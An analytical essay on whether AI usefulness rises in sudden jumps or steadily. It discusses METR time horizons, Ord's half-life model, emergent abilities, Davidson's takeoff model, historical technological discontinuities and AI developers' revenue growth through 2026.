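The rise is also less abrupt than it looks in the table. If Ledger's error rate starts at 3 per cent a step and halves every year, its chance of a clean month in successive years is 5, 22, 47, 69, 83 and 91 per cent. That is fast, but gradual enough for the firm to anticipate it. Longer jobs delay the rise without making it steeper. With 1,000 steps, it happens a little over three years later.

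### Ord's half-life

METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, times skilled people on tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes those people, at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for how success rates fall as tasks get longer. In this model, an AI system has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. The 50 per cent horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. A system that completes one-hour tasks half the time would complete two-hour tasks a quarter of the time. Ord suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, and that failing any one fails the whole task.

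On this model, the horizon for success rate *p* is ln *p* / ln 0.5 times the 50 per cent horizon. The multiplier is about 0.32 for 80 per cent success, a seventh for 90 per cent and a seventieth for 99 per cent. If horizons doubled every seven months, as METR then estimated, a system would reach 99 per cent reliability on tasks of a given length about four years after reaching 50 per cent. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, which would shorten the gap to a little over two years, still plenty of notice for a firm that needs 99 per cent reliability.

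Claude Opus 4.5 didn't fit Ord's model. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives METR's early estimates of the task length it could handle, which were 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. Given the first figure, Ord's model would have predicted 93 minutes for the second.

METR fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results. A curve through those two points implies that Opus 4.5 does worse on short tasks and better on long ones than a constant failure rate would predict. On that curve, it fails about 1 in 28 one-minute tasks rather than about 1 in 400, and completes 30 per cent of 20-hour tasks rather than 6 per cent.

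Failure may become less likely as a task goes on. Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data and found this pattern in every AI model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord accepted this finding and dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. He remained puzzled by Opus 4.5, because its curve had much the same shape as the others.

Tasks of equal length may also differ in difficulty. Say half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The system's failure rate stays constant within each task, but its overall 50 per cent horizon is 2.6 hours and its 80 per cent horizon is 38 minutes, a ratio of 0.24. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's can't be used to tell such a mixture from a falling failure rate. Using repeated attempts at the same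 tasks, Zhao finds no sign that failure rates fall within a task, though this result depends on several assumptions that the data can't confirm.

Some of the gap probably comes from the curve itself. In March, METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a few failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the whole curve. METR also found that giving all models the same slope predicted results on unseen tasks best, which is a reason not to read much into one model's ratio.

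Estimates of the 80 per cent horizon vary widely. METR's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 15 minutes. Moss's is 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen task, after allowing for differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own model, which also allows for these differences, gave recent systems 80 per cent horizons about twice as long as METR's. Ord adds that two curves fit the data about equally well but give 99 per cent horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

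### Random failures or hopeless tasks?

Buyers care whether a system's failures are spread over all tasks or concentrated in a few. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites a finding that in 83 per cent of METR's sets of repeated attempts, the attempts all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the attempts had been independent.

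If failures concentrate in certain tasks, the plumbing firm can learn which jobs Ledger always gets right and hand those over, so usefulness grows gradually. If any job might fail on any day, the firm has to check every job until failures become rare, and can then stop checking all of them at about the same time. METR's results suggest something closer to the gradual case, at least in software. But METR usually gives a system six attempts at a task, which is too few to establish that it always succeeds. A system that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would get six out of six about half the time.

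The firm can stop checking Ledger's work only once failures are rare enough. In January, METR (2026) noted that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98 per cent or more, because mistakes are costly and hard to spot. A made-up example shows how such a threshold could arise. The firm's bookkeeper takes ten hours to do the month's books by hand, or four to check Ledger's version, and redoes the books if they are wrong. An uncaught error does the firm harm equivalent to losing 210 hours of work.

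| Chance that Ledger's books are right | Hours saved if the bookkeeper checks | Hours saved if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 1.0 | −95.0 |
| 90 per cent | 5.0 | −11.0 |
| 98 per cent | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 99 per cent | 5.9 | 7.9 |
| 99.9 per cent | 6.0 | 9.8 |

At 98 per cent the firm can stop checking, and the bookkeeper's time on the books drops from 4.2 hours a month to none. Ledger's value to the firm doesn't jump at that point, because the expected loss from missed errors exactly offsets the time saved on checking. But further improvement is worth more from then on. Going from 90 to 98 per cent saves the firm less than an hour, while going from 98 to 99.9 per cent saves it four.

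### The tenth task

A job may also need several different skills, one of which the system lacks. If a job consists of ten equal tasks and the machine does its share instantly, automating five tasks lets a person finish the job twice as fast. Automating nine makes the person ten times as fast, and once all ten are automated, human working time no longer limits how much gets done.

If bookkeeping consists of ten equally long tasks and developers automate one a year, the first raises the bookkeeper's speed by 11 per cent and the ninth doubles it. Each automated task saves one-tenth of the original labour, so the saving grows steadily for a plumbing firm that needs just one set of books a month. The growing gains in speed matter where there is almost no limit to how much work people want done, as in scientific research.

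In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In his model, the quality of the parts multiplies, so a failure in one ruins the value of the rest. Suppose nine of a job's ten tasks each go right 99 per cent of the time. Raising the tenth from 50 to 99 per cent lifts the success rate of the whole job by about 45 points. If the other nine each go right only 80 per cent of the time, the same improvement adds less than 7 points. The last missing skill is therefore worth most when everything else already works. Developers then also have good reason to look for it, by the investment argument discussed earlier.

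Computer use is a real example of a weak skill. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and clicking than for software work, partly because models saw the screen poorly. Epoch AI notes that people took about 112 seconds on typical tasks in one such test and got 73 per cent right, while the best systems at the time got a little over 40 per cent. A single release that closed the gap in time horizons would have equalled five to seven doublings, or about two years of progress at 4.3 months per doubling. That is well short of the ten-year jumps that AI Impacts counts as rare.

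People can often fill such gaps, as AI Impacts argued in its reply to the argument from uneven skills. How well this works depends on how long it takes to pass work back and forth. Suppose each of the ten tasks takes an hour by hand, and the person spends some time explaining each automated task and reading the result. The time spent explaining and reading disappears once the machine does the whole job.

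| Time spent on each handover | Saved with nine tasks automated | Added by the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 hours | 1 hour |
| Half an hour | 4.5 hours | 5.5 hours |
| One hour | Nothing | 10 hours |

AI Impacts' reply is convincing when handing work between person and machine takes little effort, as when a driver follows a navigation app, but much less so when the person must understand everything the machine has done. Tom Davidson, whose takeoff model comes up below, points out that firms usually reorganise their work to make partial automation worthwhile, and that this has typically taken decades. If AI went from doing a few tasks to doing all of them within a few years, most firms would never reorganise, and much of the benefit would come when AI could do all the tasks.

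AI Impacts also considers a *human-competition threshold*, where an AI system's value might jump from little to a great deal as it goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better, even if intelligence itself has no threshold. The group counters that people vary in ability, and that how a machine compares with a person differs from task to task.

How suddenly a system becomes useful depends on how fast it improves. If bookkeepers' skill averages 100 points with a standard deviation of 15, an AI that starts at 70 and gains 10 points a year is better than 2 per cent of them at the start, half after three years and 98 per cent after six. An AI that gains 60 points a year makes the same progress in one year. AI Impacts says it would reconsider its view if the human range turned out to be very narrow in some dimension that matters everywhere.

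None of these thresholds requires general intelligence, since a system made of separate skills can cross them all.

### Ability that waits for a tool

With an overhang, a system needs only a simple change outside the model to become useful. In 2022 Takeshi Kojima and colleagues added the words "Let's think step by step" to arithmetic questions for a GPT-3 model. Its score on one set rose from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. The model already had the ability, but earlier prompts hadn't brought it out.

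Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much training compute would have to increase to match the gains from tools, prompts, agent software and fine-tuning. For most of the techniques it would have to increase more than fivefold, and for some more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training.

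Compute was also growing fast, which makes these gains look less like sudden jumps. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of leading models was increasing four- to fivefold a year, so a fivefold gain was equal to about one year of that growth, and a twentyfold gain to about two.

Later measurements show that the software around a model can affect finished work much more than it affects a typical test score. In *SWE-agent* (2024), John Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo 2,294 problems from real software projects. It solved 1.3 per cent when it was given some relevant files and had to write a correction in one go, and 12.5 per cent when software let it search the files, edit them and run the program. More recently, GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 37 points because of the software around it.

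One reason for the difference may be that long tasks give a tool many chances to help. A program that lets a model see error messages may save it from mistakes at twenty different steps. Another reason is that some tasks are impossible without the tool, so comparing the tool with extra compute hardly makes sense for those tasks. For example, a model can't learn what is in a file it can't open, however much it is trained.

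Overhangs are most likely to cause a sudden rise in usefulness when nobody has looked for them. Thousands of developers try new tools and prompts on a popular model, so they probably find most of the large, simple improvements within months. When a company keeps a model to itself, fewer people look for them.

### When a score leaps

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues listed abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had. On one arithmetic test, the smaller versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and scores began to rise sharply only at 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The small models' scores gave no way to predict this rise, and many people took such cases as evidence that general abilities can appear suddenly as models grow.

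Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that sudden jumps in ability came from the way tests were scored. The arithmetic test gave credit only when every digit was right. A model that gets each digit of a ten-digit total right 50 per cent of the time has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting the total right. At 80 per cent per digit, the chance is 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it is 60 per cent. When the researchers scored GPT-3's answers by how close they were to the correct ones, scores improved smoothly with model size. More than 92 per cent of the sudden abilities that others had reported on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

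Partial credit doesn't remove every leap. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) used scoring rules that change smoothly and still found that, on some tests, models did no better than guessing until their error at predicting text fell below a certain value. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning weak models on a task made the ability appear at a smaller model size. From this they could predict whether models with up to four times as much training compute would have the ability. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, whose analysis of about a hundred models was discussed earlier, found that several supposedly sudden abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve that they could predict from weaker models.

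All-or-nothing scoring explains many of the sudden jumps in ability, though probably not all. The jumps can still matter, because an all-or-nothing score is sometimes the correct measure of usefulness. If nine of the ten digits on the plumbing firm's tax return are right, the return is still wrong. In such cases, usefulness can jump even though the underlying skill grew smoothly.

For other products, partial credit is closer to what the buyer cares about. A translation with one clumsy sentence in ten is still useful, and so is a first draft that somebody will edit anyway. Such products should become useful gradually, well before people trust a machine to prepare their tax returns.

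Schaeffer and colleagues' result is most useful to forecasters. Someone who tracks only finished tax returns will be surprised when the score jumps, but someone who also tracks the accuracy of individual digits could have predicted roughly when it would happen. This works only if the forecaster knows which small skills the job depends on, and nobody has a list of those skills for a job like running a company.

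### Davidson's gap between 20 and 100 per cent

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model combines many of these effects into one quantity. This is how much more *effective compute* it takes to train AI that could readily do all cognitive tasks than AI that could do 20 per cent of them, weighted by economic value. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, so a method that halves the computing power needed doubles effective compute.

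The length of takeoff then depends on how large this gap is and how fast effective compute grows. Davidson's best guess for the gap is a factor of 10,000. Astral Codex Ten gives his range as 10 to a billion.

| Gap in effective compute | At 5 times a year | At 20 times a year | At 100 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| 10,000 times | 5.7 years | 3.1 years | 2 years |
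| A billion times | 12.9 years | 6.9 years | 4.5 years |

Davidson expects more than fivefold growth a year in this period, and possibly as much as 100-fold. His median estimate for takeoff is about three years, with a 25 per cent chance of less than one year and a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. These figures involve no break in the trend, so a three-year takeoff could happen without any jumps, as defined here.

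The effort of handing work over narrows the gap between AI that can do a fifth of a job and AI that can do all of it, because the first is then almost as hard to build as the second. Uneven skills widen the gap. Davidson notes that machines have taken over perhaps 80 per cent of the work people did in 1700, most of it on farms, using methods that were far from able to do the rest. AI might likewise use its speed and memory to automate a fifth of today's cognitive work, then take decades to automate the remainder. As evidence for a narrower gap, he cites the threefold difference in brain size between chimpanzees and people. A model three times as large, trained on three times as much data, needs only about ten times the compute.

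In the model, AI also speeds up AI research. Davidson expects that by the time AI can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks in the economy, it will do 20 to 40 per cent of those in AI research, which would make that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. The speed-up grows as AI takes over more of the work. In his simulations, this feedback shortens takeoff by a factor of about two and a half.

How much feedback helps depends on the tasks AI still can't do. Economists use a parameter called ρ (rho) to describe how easily one input can replace another. When ρ is zero or above, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of another. The further ρ falls below zero, the more the scarce input limits output. Davidson uses −0.5. At that value, in the simplest model of this kind, output can grow by at most a factor of 1/(1 − *a*)² if AI does a share *a* of the tasks in unlimited quantity and people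 do the rest at their old pace. The limit is 4 when AI does half the tasks and 100 when it does nine-tenths. There is no limit when AI does them all, so the last few tasks matter a great deal here too.

Astral Codex Ten tried changing the settings in Davidson's model. The predicted dates changed easily, but research still accelerated sharply unless bottlenecks became very tight or extra researchers became almost useless. The blog also worried that forecasters adjust models with so many uncertain inputs until the answer sounds reasonable. In 2023, it already thought one of Davidson's inputs, his guess that investors would recognize AI's potential around 2034, was far too late.

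Later work has concentrated on the feedback that arises when AI does AI research. Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025) estimated that once AI could do all of this research, there would be about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, even with no increase in computer chips. They gave about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025) used data from AI companies to estimate whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. In one version of their analysis they can, which would allow very fast progress without new chips. In another they hardly can, which would largely prevent it.

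Davidson's three-year estimate is also about what AI could do. He expects people to take about ten years to put AI to work across 20 to 95 per cent of economic tasks, because firms adopt new technology slowly and workers and regulators may resist. He expects fewer delays in AI research, and AI that people had lost control of would act without their approval.

The model's most important assumption is that more effective compute lets AI do more and more tasks until it can do them all. This is closer to the general-first view, though Davidson allows tasks to differ greatly in how much compute they need. If competence instead depends on data and engineering for each task, compute is a poor measure of the gap, because a developer could train with 10,000 times as much and still lack the data for many jobs.

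## Has the usefulness of AI systems grown suddenly or steadily?

AI products got far better between 2023 and late 2026, but fast progress counts as a jump only if it is far above the earlier trend. A jump in AI would be less surprising if jumps have been common in other technologies.

### How often do technologies jump?

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends, including building heights, bridge spans and chess program ratings. For each new record, the researchers calculated how many years early it came.

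*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that clearly jumped more than a century ahead of an established trend, and another 53 that made smaller or less clear-cut jumps. About a third of the trends had at least one of the large, clear jumps, which on average made up 14 per cent of a trend's total progress. Grace wrote that jumps were more common than she'd thought, though still not that common. AI Impacts' earlier count of about five came from an unfinished search.

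These rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers picked trends that looked likely to jump. The size of a jump also depends on how one extends the old trend. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. That put it around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the accelerating curve that British warships had been following.

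Several of the biggest jumps were also of little use when they happened.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress | Use at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Great Eastern* | Weight of the largest ship | About 400 | Lost money for years, then laid telegraph cable |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Worked for about a month, and was slower than a ship for messages over about 1,400 words |
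| Paris Gun, 1918 | Height a man-made object reached | 227 | Too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per kilogram of explosive | About 7,000 | Not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same energy |

This fits Christiano's expectation that usefulness changes more smoothly than other qualities. The 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. But very few trends tracked value for money, and the data for those is poor.

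The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how gaining a missing ability can cause a jump. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged in 1909, so if it could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of ships. Aeroplanes didn't have the range until 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the record liner. The record for crossing the Atlantic jumped by the equivalent of 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Speed and range had both been improving gradually, so anyone who had followed both could have predicted the jump. Grace says the same of the first intercontinental missile.

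Grace also noticed that jumps tend to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one of these changes coincided with a jump. Neither of the two AI trends, chess programs and image recognition, had a jump of ten years or more.

### Has ability jumped since GPT-4?

Epoch AI calculates that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That month, OpenAI released its first *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models had been improving by 6 points a year. Epoch AI's earlier analysis split the data at April 2024 and found gains of about 8 points a year before then and 15 after.

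The first reasoning models came closest to a jump on the index. In September 2024 o1-mini beat the previous best score by 6.6 points, and in December o1 added another 6. That put o1 8.4 points above the trend for older kinds of model, or about 16 months ahead at their pace of progress. From then until August 2026, no new record beat the previous one by more than 3.2 points.

AI Impacts counts a jump as even moderate only if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier pace, and a young field that moves this fast could hardly produce one. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. At the old pace, that gain would have taken a little under six years, so it would have fallen short of the threshold even if it had happened overnight. A sixteen-month jump is tiny next to that of the *Great Eastern*, but it matters a good deal to a firm that plans one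 year ahead.

Reasoning models also sped up progress, as Grace's pattern would suggest. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. On three of the measures, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

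Those three measures focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily use reinforcement learning. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. If reasoning models had become more intelligent in general, we would expect faster progress there as well. Epoch suggests that developers haven't trained models specifically for WeirdML's conditions. This supports the task-by-task view only weakly, since Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

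The steps have become smaller and more frequent. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead on the index has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and a typical leader has lasted about seven weeks. In AI Impacts' survey, 1.4 per cent of new data points were large, clear jumps. At that rate, 17 new records would include no such jump 79 per cent of the time. The lack of large jumps so far is therefore little evidence that AI is less prone to them than ships or bridges.

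The time horizons METR measures for AI models have also grown quickly and fairly regularly. METR acknowledged in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that it was unclear what this growth meant for the real world, since models at the time couldn't reliably handle even the work of a remote assistant.

By May 2026 the measure had reached its upper limit. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks both shorter and longer than that, including plenty that the model fails, and most of its tasks were too short.

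In November, METR published new results, based on an enlarged set of tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a 40-hour working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. METR had given Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a horizon of about 12 hours. Going from 12 to 40 hours by Astra's release in September takes 1.7 doublings in seven months, or about one every four months, which is close to the earlier trend. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between.

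### What have buyers paid?

Companies often report revenue as a *run rate*, which is a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI's was about $6 billion at the end of 2024 and a little over $20 billion a year later, according to its finance chief. Anthropic's grew from about $1 billion to about $9 billion over the same year. In August 2026 The Business Times put OpenAI's run rate above $40 billion, and Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

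The two firms' combined run rate therefore rose from about $7 billion to $29 billion during 2025 and to about $105 billion by August 2026. At its 2025 growth rate, it would have reached about $70 billion by then and $105 billion about three and a half months later.

One later report suggests more sudden growth. In September, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion, up from the $40 billion reported less than seven weeks before. At OpenAI's 2025 pace, that increase would have taken between five and six months, so even this would put revenue only about four months ahead of that pace. The lead may be smaller, because the $40 billion figure could have been out of date when it was published.

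The share of US firms using AI has grown much more slowly than the two developers' revenue. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that it had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on an unchanged question in the US Census Bureau's survey. That is an increase of about a fifth, while the developers' revenue more than tripled over a similar period. Most of the extra revenue must have come from existing customers who bought more, from consumers and from buyers in other countries. The survey also gives a small plumbing business that uses a chatbot to write one letter the same weight as a bank that has rebuilt its software department around AI.

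A run rate of $105 billion is still a little under a thousandth of world output, so even a sharp rise would not show up in the growth figures that Christiano's test uses.

### Does ability predict revenue?

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that revenue rises about tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch's index. At that rate, a gain of *x* points would multiply revenue by 10^(*x*/15).

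| Period | Gain on the index | Predicted rise in revenue | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 to December 2025 | 12.4 points | 6.7 times | 4.1 times |
| December 2025 to summer 2026 | 7.4 points | 3.1 times | 3.6 times |

The rule fits 2026 well but 2025 poorly. At the 2025 rate, a tenfold increase in revenue took a 20-point gain in ability, while in 2026 it took only 13 points.

The good fit for 2026 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because AI Futures had already seen much of the same data when it chose its ratio. The index gain runs only to June, when Claude Fable 5 set the last record in Epoch's table, while the revenue figures run to late July and August. Using Epoch's trend line to extend the index to the end of July gives a predicted rise of 4 times. Any two quantities that grow steadily will also seem to follow a rule like this, whether or not one causes the other.

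Looking at each firm separately gives a slightly better test, because their models improved by different amounts. Between late 2025 and June 2026, the score of Anthropic's best public model rose by 12.5 points, which predicts a 6.8-fold increase in revenue, and its revenue run rate grew about 7.2-fold. OpenAI's best score rose by 6.6 points, which predicts a 2.8-fold increase, and its run rate roughly doubled. Revenue grew more at the firm whose models improved more, but some of Anthropic's new revenue probably came from customers who would otherwise have paid OpenAI, so part of this pattern reflects competition rather than an increase in the usefulness of AI as a whole.

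So revenue has loosely followed ability. If ability had built up for years before AI suddenly became useful, sales would have stayed low while the index climbed, then shot up with hardly any change in the index.

### Can the models do paid work?

Revenue measures what buyers will pay for, but not whether a system can do a whole job. Two tests of this from autumn 2025 had very different results. For GDPval, OpenAI had professionals from 44 occupations blindly compare models' work with human experts' work. They judged the best model's work to be at least as good as the experts' in just under half of cases. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI gave AI systems complete freelance projects, such as an animation or an architectural drawing. The best system produced work that a client would have accepted for only 2.5 per cent of the projects.

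The GDPval tasks came with clear instructions and the necessary files, while the freelance projects often required several kinds of software and a finished product. The GDPval result is therefore more relevant to a plumbing firm that wants a first draft of a bid, and the freelance result is more relevant to one that wants to hand over its bookkeeping without checking the work.

OpenAI has since moved to a harder version of its test, GDPval v2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, launched in November, scored 6.2 points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. The new model also scored 5.2 points higher on Agents' Last Exam, another test of professional work, at less than a third of the older model's cost. These are ordinary gains for two and a half months, and OpenAI has an interest in reporting them.

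The fall in cost may matter more to buyers than the extra points. Suppose having a model sort out a disputed bill costs a firm $40 and saves it $30 of staff time. The firm won't use the model. If the cost falls to a third, about $13, the firm will use it for every disputed bill, even if the model is no more capable.

OpenAI also reports a consistency score for questions that require an analyst to find figures in real spreadsheets and reports. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of them correctly on all five attempts. On the rest, more than a third, it gave at least one wrong answer that somebody would have to catch.

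Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. The six included the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index, so a model can have a record score on the index and still fall short at an ordinary research job.

METR's November tests suggest that AI models struggle with tasks that depend on judgement and that no program can mark. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

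This is roughly what the task-by-task view predicts, since developers can't easily train models for work they can't score. Someone who holds the general-first view could answer that the models are just developing judgement later than coding ability. To decide between the two views, METR would need to repeat these tests on several generations of models and see whether the scores rise without training aimed at raising them.

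### Did coding agents arrive in December 2025?

The best-known candidate for a jump in usefulness is the *coding agent*, a system that writes, runs and corrects software with little supervision. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in early 2026 that he had gone from doing about 80 per cent of his programming by hand in November to leaving about 80 per cent of it to agents in December. Many other programmers described a similar change around the same time.

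GPT-5.2 Pro set a record of 155.1 on Epoch's index on 11 December. The trend line for that day is 155.0, so ability did not jump that month.

A small improvement could still have changed how people worked. Suppose a programmer needs 60 minutes to write a piece of code by hand. Instructing an agent and checking its code takes her 40 minutes, and if the agent fails, she then spends the full 60 writing the code herself. With an agent that succeeds 60 per cent of the time, the average is 64 minutes, so she writes everything by hand. At 75 per cent, the average falls to 55 minutes, so she gives every task to the agent, even though this saves her only five minutes per task compared with writing by hand.

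Reports like Karpathy's can therefore be accurate and still greatly overstate how much more useful the agents became. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for the effect in finished software. They found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match.

These figures make sense if writing code is only part of the work of releasing a program. If coding originally took a bit over a third of the time, writing code 2.8 times as fast while everything else went on at the old pace would raise releases by 30 per cent. The rest of the time would go on things like deciding what to build, testing it and dealing with users. This is the problem of the last few tasks again. Some of the missing benefit may also come later, since a program started in spring might not be ready until the following year.

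Coding agents are still the clearest case of a quick change in what people do with AI. The change was mostly confined to one occupation, programming, where a computer can check much of the work. AI seems to have reached the level of ability needed for that kind of work, rather than suddenly becoming useful at everything.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Anthropic claims an even steeper rise inside the company. It says Claude, under human supervision, "led" less than 1 per cent of its AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, which is a reason for caution.

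It is also hard to say how many years of progress this represents, because the earlier share was so close to zero. AI Impacts leaves out such cases for that reason. Steady improvement can also make a share rise steeply. If the difficulty of research tasks follows a bell curve, going from 1 to 26 per cent takes an improvement of 1.7 standard deviations. The same improvement again would bring the share to about 85 per cent, leaving little room for further gains. A rise to 85 per cent by early 2027, though dramatic, would therefore fit the existing trend.

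In November METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress. According to the blogger thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that AI's own research work probably caused most of the increase. METR had access to unreleased Anthropic models, but the published version of the study leaves out some of the most important evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

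Epoch's public scores partly support the idea that progress has sped up. The score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025. Over roughly the next eight months, to June 2026, it rose by 15.6 points. That is a pace of 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast, but about 3 of those 15.6 points only closed the gap with OpenAI. No Claude model in Epoch's table had beaten the June score by mid-August, and measuring to then lowers the pace to 18 points a year. The best public score from any company rose at about 15 points a year in the first half of 2026, close to the earlier rate.

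In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that even insiders get less out of the models than the benchmarks suggest. He cites OpenAI figures showing that the length of real research tasks its models complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly than METR's trend between June and October 2026. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to be able to mark them.

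Naam and METR could both be right, because Naam's evidence comes mostly from OpenAI and Google, while METR's study concerns Anthropic. They also measure different things. AI could double the pace of research by running thousands of short, tidy experiments without becoming much better at long, messy projects.

Mathematics may offer a more sudden case. In November, thezvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The first version of the proof had 17.4 million lines of Lean, and Anthropic later used Claude to cut it to 76,000. A computer can check each step of such a proof, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the conjecture.

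If the proof stands, it is an extraordinary achievement, but one solved problem can't show whether progress jumped. Measuring a jump would require a long record of how difficult a problem AI could solve each year, which nobody had. Proofs also require about as little judgement as any intellectual work, because a checker can determine whether each attempt is correct. The same models may still be unable to design a test that METR's staff would use.

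### How have the forecasts fared?

| Forecast | Record up to November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Christiano: weaker systems sell first, and revenue rises for years before superhuman AI | Revenue has multiplied every year, and each leading model has replaced one that was nearly as good |
| Hanson: progress comes from many small insights, so rivals stay close | The lead on Epoch's index lasts about seven weeks |
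| Drexler: specialised services spread from task to task | Developers sell a few general models, but adapt them to particular jobs |
| Yudkowsky: one system arrives suddenly, with world output near its old path until then | World output is near its old path, and no such system has appeared |
| Byrnes: a brain-like learner goes quickly from unimportant to superhuman | Nobody has shown one |
| One missing skill: a particular job changes suddenly | Programming came close in December 2025 |

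Christiano's predictions have held up best so far. Coding assistants have improved step by step, much as he predicted. Hanson was right that rivals would stay close, at least among released models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026, a level the best model had reached a little over four months earlier. But this doesn't show that progress takes thousands of small insights, because rivals could also stay close by buying chips and copying published methods.

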